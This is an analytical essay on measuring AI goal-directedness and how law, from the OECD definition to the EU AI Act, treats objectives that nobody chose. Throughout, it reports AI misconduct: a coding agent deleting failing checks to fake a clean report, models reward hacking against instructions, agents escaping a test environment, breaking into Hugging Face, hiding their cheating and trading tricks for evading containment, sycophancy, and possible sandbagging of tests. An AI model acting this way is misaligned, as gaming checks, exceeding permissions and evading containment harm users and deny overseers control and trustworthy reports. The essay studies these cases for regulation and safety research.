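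The researchers gave eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI four tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In the first, a model had to build the highest possible two-block tower, using measurements that were off by about 10% but could be repeated without limit. In the second, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. The third also required it to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced by random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted it. The fourth combined the first three. To estimate each model's capabilities, the researchers tested it separately on parts of the tasks, such as measuring a single block.

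Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests the score captures a fairly stable trait. But all eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents companies sell now.

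This evaluation can't detect a goal that isn't in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some models may have been balancing the task against habits from training, such as keeping answers short. A coding agent that deletes checks could get a perfect score if the prompt asked for passing tests and the researchers counted the tests that passed.

Arghal and colleagues tested a model's behaviour and also examined its internal workings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, navigate grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid didn't significantly change its performance, so it wasn't just favouring certain directions. But when two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

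It also made more wrong moves in larger and more cluttered grids, which might mean that it was less committed to the goal or had an inaccurate picture of the grid. To find out which, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid that placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Still, they suggest that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid.

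### Plans and goals inside networks

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of a language model, Llama 2, to detect whether training had scored the model on every word fragment or on only one per text. They treated the second, sparser kind of training as a stand-in for goal-directedness, because sparse rewards force a system in a simple environment to look further ahead. The classifier also worked on models trained with a different set of maths problems. However, it detects a kind of training, which may not be the same thing as goal-directedness, and it doesn't identify any particular goal.

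In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps, but nobody had built a planning procedure into the network.

The researchers used probes to read from the network's internal activity whether it represented a future push of a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it replaced blocked routes. The researchers could make the network form and carry out a plan they chose by altering this internal activity, which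 shows that the routes were part of what caused its moves.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They could predict which with 82% accuracy from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71% of the time.

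Halfway through the network, 11 channels (grids of activity that correspond roughly to the maze) tracked the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from another maze changed the network's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the network to a spot with no cheese. But moving the real cheese steered the network better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must track it too.

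These results are hard to fit into a form with one line for "objective", because the maze network works towards one of two places, depending on the layout, and the designers wanted only one of them.

Changing a language model's goal is harder than reading it. Using probes on the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues could predict its next move 66% of the time after it had finished reasoning, compared with 25% by chance. But in their preliminary experiments, replacing the activity in one layer at the points the probes had read had no effect. Replacement worked only when they did it in every layer at once and in other places in the text. A probe can therefore find information that the model isn't using at that point, and an inspector who relies on a probe alone may mistake that information for a goal.

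### The case against objective measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), the philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that this whole line of research rests on a mistake, because nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and the researcher chooses the model.

Their main argument is that the same behavior can fit many goals, because each detail we add to a goal's description gives a different goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now, or it may want to secure it for later.

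They also argue that the formal models fail when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Diagrams made for a single agent can't represent this circular dependence, and the methods that can represent it soon require too much computation. This is a serious problem for a coding agent that works with helpers.

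Rajcic and Søgaard argue that inspecting a network's internals doesn't reveal its goal, because different networks can pursue the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from the weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance. A goal may also depend on things outside the system, as when a mouse is looking for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow.

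The experiment shows less than they conclude from it. The networks only sorted data points into two groups, which hardly counts as having a goal, and a classifier that finds no pattern in raw weights may be the wrong tool. Bush et al. and Mini et al. instead studied the activity of one network at a time and then changed it. Raising one number made a network walk to an empty corner, and that effect isn't just a matter of interpretation.

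The same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal, but an inspector rarely needs a complete description. She needs to choose between a few that lead to different behaviour in cases that matter. We can offer a mouse a yellow sponge to find out whether it wants cheese or anything yellow. Similarly, we can test whether a coding agent's goal is working software or a clean report by giving it jobs in which it can't achieve both. We don't have to settle whether its goal is clean reports in general or only this one, unless someone's rights depend on the difference.

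A researcher chooses the model, but not how well it predicts. Two people who agree on the candidate goals, the options and the observations will get the same MEG score, and the system's next choice can prove either of them wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that such measures are useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without assuming any goals. An inspector who took this approach would often run the same experiments but describe the results more cautiously.

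### What a score could prove

A measurement of an AI system's goals depends on assumptions, as does much ordinary evidence. An investigator who works out a car's speed from its skid marks makes assumptions about the tyres and the road, and the other side can dispute them. A measurement of goals could serve as evidence in the same way if whoever presents it says which goals they compared and in which situations.

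Suppose an inspector gives the coding agent 20 jobs, each with a bug it can't fix. It can either delete the failing check or leave it and report the bug. It deletes the check in 16 of them. This gives about 0.28 bits per job for the goal of a clean report, or 5.6 bits in total, which means these choices are about 47 times as likely from an agent that pursues a clean report with 80% reliability as from one that chooses at random.

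That evidence is useful but weaker than it seems. The inspector picked the figure of 80% after seeing the results, which slightly favors the hypothesis. More importantly, she has only ruled out random choice. A simple habit of deleting whatever fails would also explain the 16 deletions. To rule out that habit, she would need jobs in which deleting the check doesn't produce a clean report, as in the causal test.

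A good score also doesn't guarantee that we can predict what the system will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that prediction can fail even if we know exactly what a system is trying to achieve, it always chooses what it believes is best, and it has learned the true effects of its actions in its usual environment.

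Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In its usual environment, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different pictures of how blood pressure affects the treatments both fit everything anyone has observed:

| | A works | B works | The AI's choice |
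|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, with the drug | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second picture, with the drug | 80% | 40% | A |

No amount of watching the AI in its usual environment will show which picture it has learned, so we can't say which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can at least rule out some choices, which tends to be easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. Ordinary repair jobs may therefore give enough evidence about the coding agent's goals to explain what it did in another repair job, but not to predict what it would do with access to a live database.

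## The argument that every AI objective traces back to a human

What the coding agent pursues would matter less if all its objectives came from a human. The OECD (2024) makes a claim of this kind in the explanatory memorandum published with its revised definition. According to the OECD post presenting the memorandum, a system's objective setting "can always be traced back to a human" who originates the development process, even when the objectives are implicit.

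Someone who wants to defend definitions built on human-given objectives could turn this claim into an argument:

1. A human starts every process that develops an AI system.
2. Every objective the system has therefore descends from human choices.
3. An objective that descends from human choices is human-given.
4. Definitions built on human-given objectives therefore cover every AI system.

The OECD asserts only the first two steps. It didn't need the others, because its member countries had just removed "human-defined" from the definition. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* attributes the removal to AI systems' capacity to learn new objectives. This is compatible with the OECD's account, because a process that a human started can lead a system to learn an objective nobody had in mind.

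### What a human origin establishes

Step 1 is true of today's systems. It would still be true if an agent trained a second model and that model trained a third, as long as a person had started the first agent. But the step is uninformative because it applies equally to a spam filter and to a system forty generations removed from anyone's instructions.

An objective may also trace back to several humans. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) describe a company that takes a freely available language model, puts it in a loop that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. They argue that the company has fundamentally changed what the system can do, and that the AI Act doesn't make clear who is liable for the resulting behaviour. The system's objectives trace back to the model's developer, whoever wrote the software for the loop, and the company that combined the two.

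An objective may also come from a human without anyone being able to trace it back to that person. Arbel and colleagues treat connecting an AI's actions to a human as an unsolved legal problem. People who might be liable have a reason to hide their connection to an agent, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity. The claim that objectives "can always be traced" to a human is therefore more plausible as a description of where they come from than of what an investigator could prove.

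Step 2 leaves out how much the human choices determined. The OECD post covers this more carefully in its discussion of where a machine's intelligence comes from. Engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, which were enough for it to play legal moves but not good ones. Its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how the game might continue. The same distinction applies to the coding agent's objectives. The developer supplied an instruction, and the provider supplied tools that made it possible to install a library, but neither supplied the aim of installing it.

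### Caused, chosen and authorised

Step 3 seems plausible because "human-given" can mean at least three things:

- *Caused*: the system would not have the objective if some human had acted differently.
- *Chosen*: a human had this objective in mind and selected it for the system.
- *Authorised*: someone entitled to decide allowed the system to pursue it, either specifically or as part of a wider permission.

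The developer chose, authorised and caused the objective of passing the tests, so it is human-given in all three senses. She also caused the agent to install the library and probably authorised it, since anyone who hands over failing tests and a command line can expect some upgrades, but she didn't choose it. If the agent deletes the checks, humans caused that aim but neither chose nor authorised it. An objective can also be chosen but not authorised, for example if an employee secretly tells the agent to copy colleagues' salary records.

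The OECD's claim about origins supports only the conclusion that humans caused an AI's objectives. The phrase "human-defined" suggests that humans chose them, because we don't normally say that people defined something they never thought of. Accountability often depends on authorisation. For example, according to the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, an employer can be liable for harm that an employee causes with the employer's authority, or that the employer approves afterwards. Step 3 moves from "caused" to "chosen" or "authorised" only by using one word for all three.

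A defender could reply that developers do much more than start a process, since they select the training data, design the rewards, decide which tools an agent gets and can refuse to release it. This is a good reason to hold them responsible, but it doesn't show that they chose the result. Legal responsibility doesn't require that they did. Under the Restatement, employers are also liable for carelessness in selecting or supervising the people who work for them, whether or not they wanted the harm.

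### Four aims that nobody in charge chose

Suppose a bakery tells its driver to deliver the bread by eight and never to use the farm track. The driver is late, takes the track and breaks a gate. We can compare this shortcut with three other aims:

| Aim | Did those in charge cause it? | Did they choose it? | Did they authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's shortcut | Yes | No | No, they forbade it |
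| A child's ambition to become a drummer | Yes, in part | No | Only if the parents' permission counts |
| The assignment the coding agent writes for its helper | Yes | No | Only if permission to delegate extends to it |
| A problem that a model invents for its own training | Yes | No | Yes, as part of a general permission |

The bakery may have to pay for the gate even though it had forbidden the shortcut. Under the Restatement, an employee's act falls outside the job when it is part of an independent course of conduct not intended to serve any of the employer's purposes. The driver was trying to deliver the bread on time. It would be different if he or she had used the van to rob a shop. Arbel and colleagues cite a 1995 California case in which a hospital was not vicariously liable for a sexual assault by an employee, because the assault was outside the scope of the job.

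These rules were made for people, and courts may not apply them to software. But they show that the outcome can depend on what the driver was trying to do, as well as on who sent the driver. Similarly, it might matter whether the coding agent deleted the checks to satisfy the developer or for some unrelated end.

Nobody would call the child's ambition "parent-defined", though her parents raised her and perhaps paid for the drums. A defender of the argument could object that developers control a model's training far more closely than parents control a childhood. Arbel and colleagues offer a better comparison, to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn only to avoid the living room, and still urinate in the bedroom. The owner chose when to scold the puppy but didn't choose the rule it learned.

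The helper's assignment is harder to assess because permissions can become vague as they are passed on. The developer may have allowed the coding agent to start helpers without considering what it might tell them to do. Nannini and colleagues say that agents that delegate to other agents create "recursive accountability chains", and that the European standards being drafted for the AI Act don't cover this risk.

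In *Absolute Zero*, the model proposed its own problems, and the researchers wrote the rule that scored them. They authorised this kind of activity in advance, without seeing the individual problems. We can't tell from that permission what the model will pursue after training. Arbel and colleagues suspect that extensive training on automatically checked tasks makes models inclined, as well as able, to pursue goals.

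### Effects, permissions and goals

Lawyers disagree about how much an agent's goals should matter to regulators. Nannini and colleagues make a strong case that regulators can do a lot without knowing those goals. In their view, agents always fall under the AI Act's definition, and their effects on the outside world determine which other rules apply. If a company sells the coding agent as a program that connects to a network, it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If the agent processes personal data, data protection law applies, and if someone uses it to screen job applicants, the AI Act treats it as high-risk. A provider can list the agent's possible actions, the data it uses and the people it affects without determining its goals.

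The text of the statutes supports this view well. The evidence is less clear on the remark that a system "modifying its intended domain of use or its goals" without outside control is science fiction. In the reported escapes, agents mostly seem to have kept the goal of doing well on a test. According to a comment in SecurityBrief UK, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, left its intended scope, but its objective "remained unchanged throughout".

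However, the phrase the paper quotes from the ISO/IEC standard covers domain of use *or* goals. OpenAI meant the agent to work inside a test environment, but it continued working outside it. If leaving the intended domain counts as modifying it, part of the science fiction scenario happened within months of the paper's publication in April 2026. One could answer that the agent left its intended domain without changing it.

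Nannini and colleagues also concede that an objective's human origin is not enough for compliance. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

Osmond and Jego argue that regulators should look at permissions instead of goals. They surveyed eleven official and industry frameworks and found that many describe agents as if they reasoned, decided and learned like people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, for example, warned that agents might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego reply that a language model only predicts text, which ordinary software then turns into actions. In their view, the prompt, the permissions and this software strictly limit what an agent does, so if it reads data it shouldn't, the developer has failed to restrict its access.

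The best argument for their view is that an inspector can check permissions directly. If the provider had not let the coding agent edit the test files, the agent could not have deleted the checks, whatever its goal was. A regulator who spends months debating the agent's intentions may overlook that nobody set this restriction.

But permissions only limit what an agent can do. They don't explain why one company's agent repairs the library while another's, with the same access, deletes the checks. Prompts are even weaker limits. When METR asked models not to reward hack, they usually reward hacked anyway. Osmond and Jego make a similar objection to a proposal for agents that reason about whether their actions comply with a treaty, which they call "merely advanced prompt engineering" and not a structural constraint. The system prompt isn't a structural constraint either, though they count it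 among an agent's strict bounds.

Osmond and Jego's exception for developers who fail to restrict access also covers some of the most important cases, including the one in which OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the agent. They don't claim that developers choose everything an agent aims at. They describe its intermediate actions as "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans define them.

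Arbel and colleagues think these gaps make agents' goals important. They list six influences on those goals: the training data, the examples and rewards meant to teach a model good behaviour, the rewards for automatically checked tasks, the provider's system prompt, the user's prompt, and the environment. No one controls all six. In the coding agent's case, the people who trained the model didn't know about the outdated library, the developer who wrote the instruction didn't know what the training had rewarded, and none of them chose the goal of a clean report.

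The experiments on learned goals support this part of their argument. Arbel and colleagues add that a 2025 version of ChatGPT flattered users and reinforced paranoid ideas after training rewarded responses that users liked. They also mention AI trading agents that developed pump-and-dump strategies, which drive up a price to sell at the top, though no human had asked them to.

They conclude from this that the law should also penalize AI agents themselves. They compare the alternative to a legal system that could punish only Walmart, and never the employee, for an employee's murderous rampage. This conclusion needs more support than the claim about goals, because penalties are useful only if they change what agents do. Arbel and colleagues say that models adapt to legal incentives in an interactive simulation the team built, but that is weaker evidence than a record of agents responding to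 real penalties.

Much of what these lawyers say is compatible. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to tie every AI action to a human, and the AI Act can apply to an agent whose goals nobody chose. They disagree mainly about whether regulators should consider goals at all. In the case of the deleted checks, the permissions explain how the agent could delete them, and the agent's effects determine which laws apply. But an inspector couldn't tell from either whether the agent is likely to find another way to produce a clean report once it can no longer edit the tests.

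### Looking for a system outside the older wording

Although the traceability argument fails, the law can still cover agents that form their own subgoals. One human-defined objective is enough to bring a system under the older wording, whatever else the system pursues. The OECD's 2019 text also covers any system that "can" produce outputs for such an objective, so the coding agent is still covered while it deletes checks, because it remains able to produce those outputs.

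A system falls outside this wording only if it has no human-defined objective. A language model that has just finished its initial training is covered, even if nobody has decided what to use it for. Arbel and colleagues say that such a model isn't oriented towards any particular goal, except perhaps predicting the next piece of text, but developers defined that objective.

Agents that ignore their instructions are another possible counterexample. In an evaluation reported on Euronext, the UK's AI Security Institute put agents through a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent. It said some agents had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. The agents were still taking part in a test that humans had set, so they would count as AI systems under either wording.

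The coding agent's helper is the closest to a real exception. According to Nannini and colleagues, the difficult question about agents is often how many AI systems a product contains. A provider that also sells an agent's three sub-agents as separate products may have four systems, but it may have just one if it uses them only as parts of the agent. If the coding agent and its helper are one system, that system's objective is the developer's instruction. But if the helper is a separate system, its immediate objective is text that a machine wrote, and a company might argue that no human defined it.

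The argument that a separately sold helper has no human-given objective would probably fail, because the company selling it will have designed it for something, such as finding information in documents. The argument would be stronger if an agent had built and trained the helper without a human deciding what it was for. The EU's wording avoids the problem because an explicit objective counts no matter who or what wrote it.

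### The European inquiry into escaped agents

The first major dispute over the AI Act and agents that exceeded their assignments is not about how the Act defines AI. On 31 July 2026, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models.

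The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) describes a later case, in which agents used a German site to exchange answers to test questions and tricks for getting past the restrictions meant to contain them. A European Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report and said there had been "many losses of control recently".

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The EU's AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its questions to leading developers include whether their models run in environments the models can't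 break out of.

The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. If it finds a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of yearly sales.

The reported legal dispute is about the AI Act's research exemptions, not the word "objective". The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents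 could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

It is also unclear where a test ends. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which discusses medical AI, describes the boundary between laboratory research and real-world deployment as blurred and calls for clearer guidance. Its examples include companies that might try to get around the rules by adding live data to a simulated environment. OpenAI's case is different because its staff did not plan for the agent to reach real systems. OpenAI could argue that its staff never began a real-world test. The Commission could answer that the break-in still affected a real organisation.

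The exemptions depend largely on what the humans were doing and why. OpenAI's staff were running a test, and testing remained their purpose while the agent was breaking into Hugging Face. Calling the agent's objective human-defined or implicit would not settle whether the staff's purpose still exempts OpenAI once the agent has left the test.

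## What a legal rule about AI goals would need

Lawyers in the European inquiry can argue about research exemptions without determining what the escaped agents were trying to do, so legislators might be able to leave AI goals out of the law.

### Rules that leave goals out

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, companies might escape liability by using AI. They would therefore apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, regardless of intent. The people and companies behind a program would have to take reasonable care in designing, training and using it. Where a law requires intention, courts would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences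 of its actions.

Contract law has long worked similarly. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) describe a 1954 case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers what a person thought. In the United States, a politician who sues a critic for defamation must show that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Otherwise, fear of lawsuits might silence honest critics. A program has no political liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same leeway.

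This approach works well for compensation. Suppose the coding agent's library upgrade takes a customer's payment system offline for a day. The customer can ask whether the provider tested the agent properly and limited its access, without proving what goal the agent was pursuing.

Other lawyers would focus on what an agent can do. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) emphasise APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests to another. An airline's interface might let an agent book a seat but not change the price. Desai and Riedl prefer such limits to the incentives and penalties the law uses on human agents. But they also want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users, and loyalty depends on whose ends an agent serves.

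The British government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation described AI by its adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that training can enable a system to make inferences its programmers didn't foresee. Autonomy means that a system can make some decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control. This description doesn't depend on who sets the objective. The coding agent has both characteristics, but so does a rival agent that would never delete a check, so the description doesn't distinguish between them.

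All these approaches work poorly when an agent has a harmful aim but has not yet had an opportunity to do harm. Suppose two coding agents have each completed 500 jobs on systems where they couldn't edit the tests. Both repaired the software every time, one because it aims to produce working software and the other because repairing it was the only way to get a clean report. Their conduct, permissions and autonomy have been identical. If a customer now lets both edit the tests, only the second will start deleting checks.

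Ayres and Balkin could reply that a reasonable developer would have tested for this, since the duties they propose for makers of language models include thorough testing. That is a good reply, but testing for this means looking for a goal, so their standard would require a careful developer to find out about a system's goals.

Goals also affect what a developer can foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, expects developers to claim that they couldn't have foreseen a harm because it came about in a novel or obscure way. It argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility. Suppose the second agent, locked out of the tests again, gets a clean report by changing the server's clock. A provider who knew that the agent worked towards clean reports could have predicted that it would look for some way around the tests, even if nobody could have predicted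 that it would use the clock.

### Rules that already refer to goals

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks developers of the most advanced models to consider a model's *propensities*, or tendencies, as possible sources of risk. These include misalignment with human intent, "goal-pursuing", "harmful resistance to goal modification", "power-seeking" and "colluding" with other AI systems.

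Resistance to goal modification is fairly easy to test. An evaluator could change the coding agent's instruction halfway through a job and see whether it keeps following the old one. "Goal-pursuing" is much vaguer, because the glossary doesn't define it and every useful agent pursues goals. The drafters presumably meant some excessive or harmful kind of pursuit, but an evaluator can't tell from the text how much is too much. The vagueness matters less than it would in a ban, because developers only have to consider these propensities when they identify risks.

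The Code also distinguishes what a model tends to do from what its developer intends. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, developers who sign must specify how they intend their models to operate. An evaluator can compare this specification with the model's propensities.

However, few companies have to do any of this. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The chapter covers models, not the systems other companies build with them, although model developers should consider such uses when they are foreseeable. A small company that turns somebody else's model into a coding agent therefore has no duty under the chapter to look for the agent's goals.

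In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a stricter rule for *long-term planning agents*, which they defined as algorithms designed to produce plans and prefer the one they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. The rule would forbid companies to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Cohen and his colleagues doubt that testing could show such an agent to be safe, because it might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

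This definition doesn't require that a human chose the goal, but the word "designed" could cause problems. Nobody designed the Sokoban network to plan, yet it learned to do so. A company could argue that its agent also learned long-term planning in training and so wasn't designed for it. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a long period. The coding agent plans for one night, but a customer might put the same model in charge of a program for five years.

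The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines what it forbids mostly by capabilities. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

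The proposed ban would also cover systems with any one of six "precursor" traits that, in its words, "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The magazine objects that current models, as the sponsors themselves describe them, would be illegal.

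Whether the coding agent has the first trait depends on how much it could speed up an AI company's research, not on its goal. An agent whose only goal is working software could be illegal if it is good enough at its job, while a less capable agent whose goal is clean reports might be legal. Supporters can answer that nobody should wait for evidence of a bad aim when the harm could be irreversible. Capabilities are also usually easier to test than goals, although a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

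In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a voluntary risk-management profile for agentic AI that treats the pursuit of unintended goals as a risk in its own right. This is closer to the problem of the deleted checks. But whoever applies the profile has to decide whose intentions count, because the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the customer may all have intended different things.

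### How the law of intent treats means and side effects

A rule about goals also has to distinguish a system's goals from everything else the system causes. The law has long made this distinction for people through the concept of intent. Courts usually infer intent from conduct and circumstances, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay point out that intent has never been simply a matter of what went on in someone's mind.

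The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, distinguishes four grades of culpability. Here they are in simplified form, with examples of what a court might find if the coding agent were a person:

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acting in order to bring about the result | Deleting the checks to get a clean report |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain that the result will follow | Installing a library that is known to break another part of the program |
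| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | Installing the library despite a warning that it might break something |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Installing the library without reading the warning |

The law normally treats a chosen means as used on purpose, even if the person regrets having to use it. It can treat a side effect as caused knowingly if the person was almost sure it would happen. In tort law, which covers compensation for harm, that can be enough for intent. Ayres and Balkin quote the rule that someone who acts despite being substantially certain of a consequence "is treated by the law as if he had in fact desired" it. Under this rule, Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money, would have intended to destroy Alice's car if he was sure the fire would reach it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition,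 he did not intend to destroy the car, because its destruction was only a side effect.

Both answers are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Alice should be compensated whether the damage to her car was a means or a side effect. But predicting what Bob will do next requires knowing which it was. If Alice had parked elsewhere, Bob would not have gone there to burn her car.

The law also uses purpose to deal with harm that hasn't happened yet. A person who enters a building to steal can be guilty of burglary without having taken anything. The intruder's aim makes the entry more serious because it indicates what would have come next. A regulator lacks this kind of information about the two coding agents with identical records.

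Hal Ashton adapted these ideas to software in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. Ashton says an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can recognise or infer the result, expects that its action can cause it, and aims at it. The test uses the algorithm's own expectations, so a result it didn't expect isn't intended. Intent also doesn't require success, so an agent that tries to delete the checks and finds the file locked has the same intent as one that succeeds. Ashton also defines intent for means, and *oblique* intent for side effects that the algorithm considers almost certain.

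Ashton's conditions are clear enough to apply when engineers can read an algorithm's predictions and preferences from its code, as they can with a simple trading program. For a language model, an investigator has to infer both from experiments and logs. The aim is the hardest to infer, because an agent may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

Ashton's notions of intent separate cases that Ayres and Balkin's presumption treats alike. If a court presumes that the agent intended every foreseeable consequence, the broken part of the program and the deleted checks both count as intended. This is harmless if the court only has to decide who pays, but it would be a mistake in a safety review. A warning about the side effect might be enough to stop the agent from breaking the program, while an agent that deletes checks because it wants a clean report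 will look for another way to get one.

Gervais and Nay propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The two behavioural factors are whether the system chooses its own means and whether it keeps pursuing an objective despite obstacles. In 50 trials with repeated failures, their agents never drifted from their assigned goal. Under extreme constraints, some agents switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand, although nothing in their prompts had suggested it.

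Those results support the claim that agents persist, but they don't help identify a goal that nobody assigned. Gervais and Nay's other factors are whether the designers encouraged people to rely on the system, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. These are sensible reasons for holding a company to a stricter standard, but they aren't evidence of what a system pursues. A hospital's opaque record-sorting program could meet all three and still have no harmful aim. A rule meant to identify goals should separate factors that justify a stricter standard from factors that show what a system pursues.

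Some proposals start from the law rather than from goals, but they still need a notion of intent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing AI agents to obey human laws. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists "lawlessness" as a propensity and defines it by the legal duties of a person in a similar position. But whether such a person has committed fraud, for example, depends on whether they meant to deceive. An agent that must avoid fraud therefore needs a test for its own intent, and so does anyone checking its compliance.

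### What the rule has to settle

The rule shouldn't assume who set the goal. Suppose a developer and a coding agent each give a different helper the same word-for-word assignment to find a setting in the documentation. If the helpers run on the same model with the same tools, we should expect them to behave the same way. There is then no reason for a rule meant to identify what they work towards to cover only the helper that the developer instructed.

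The rule also has to say whether it means the instruction a system is given, a goal it learned in training, or a subgoal it forms itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their instruction was to answer test questions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand of them took part, to find answers that would complete the assignment. Getting into the company's systems was a subgoal. Training may also have given the models a learned goal, such as a high score, that made this subgoal more likely. Someone who listed the objective only as "answer the questions" would describe the instruction correctly but omit the subgoal and any learned goal, which a regulator would want to know about.

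The rule should also name the evidence that counts. Axios adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked of them. Messages like these are valuable because the agents wrote them while they were acting. An agent's later explanation is worth much less, and Reed and colleagues warn that it has "no necessary connection with the truth". The best evidence would come from experiments in which the suspected goal and its alternatives lead to different behaviour, and investigators would have to state which alternatives they considered.

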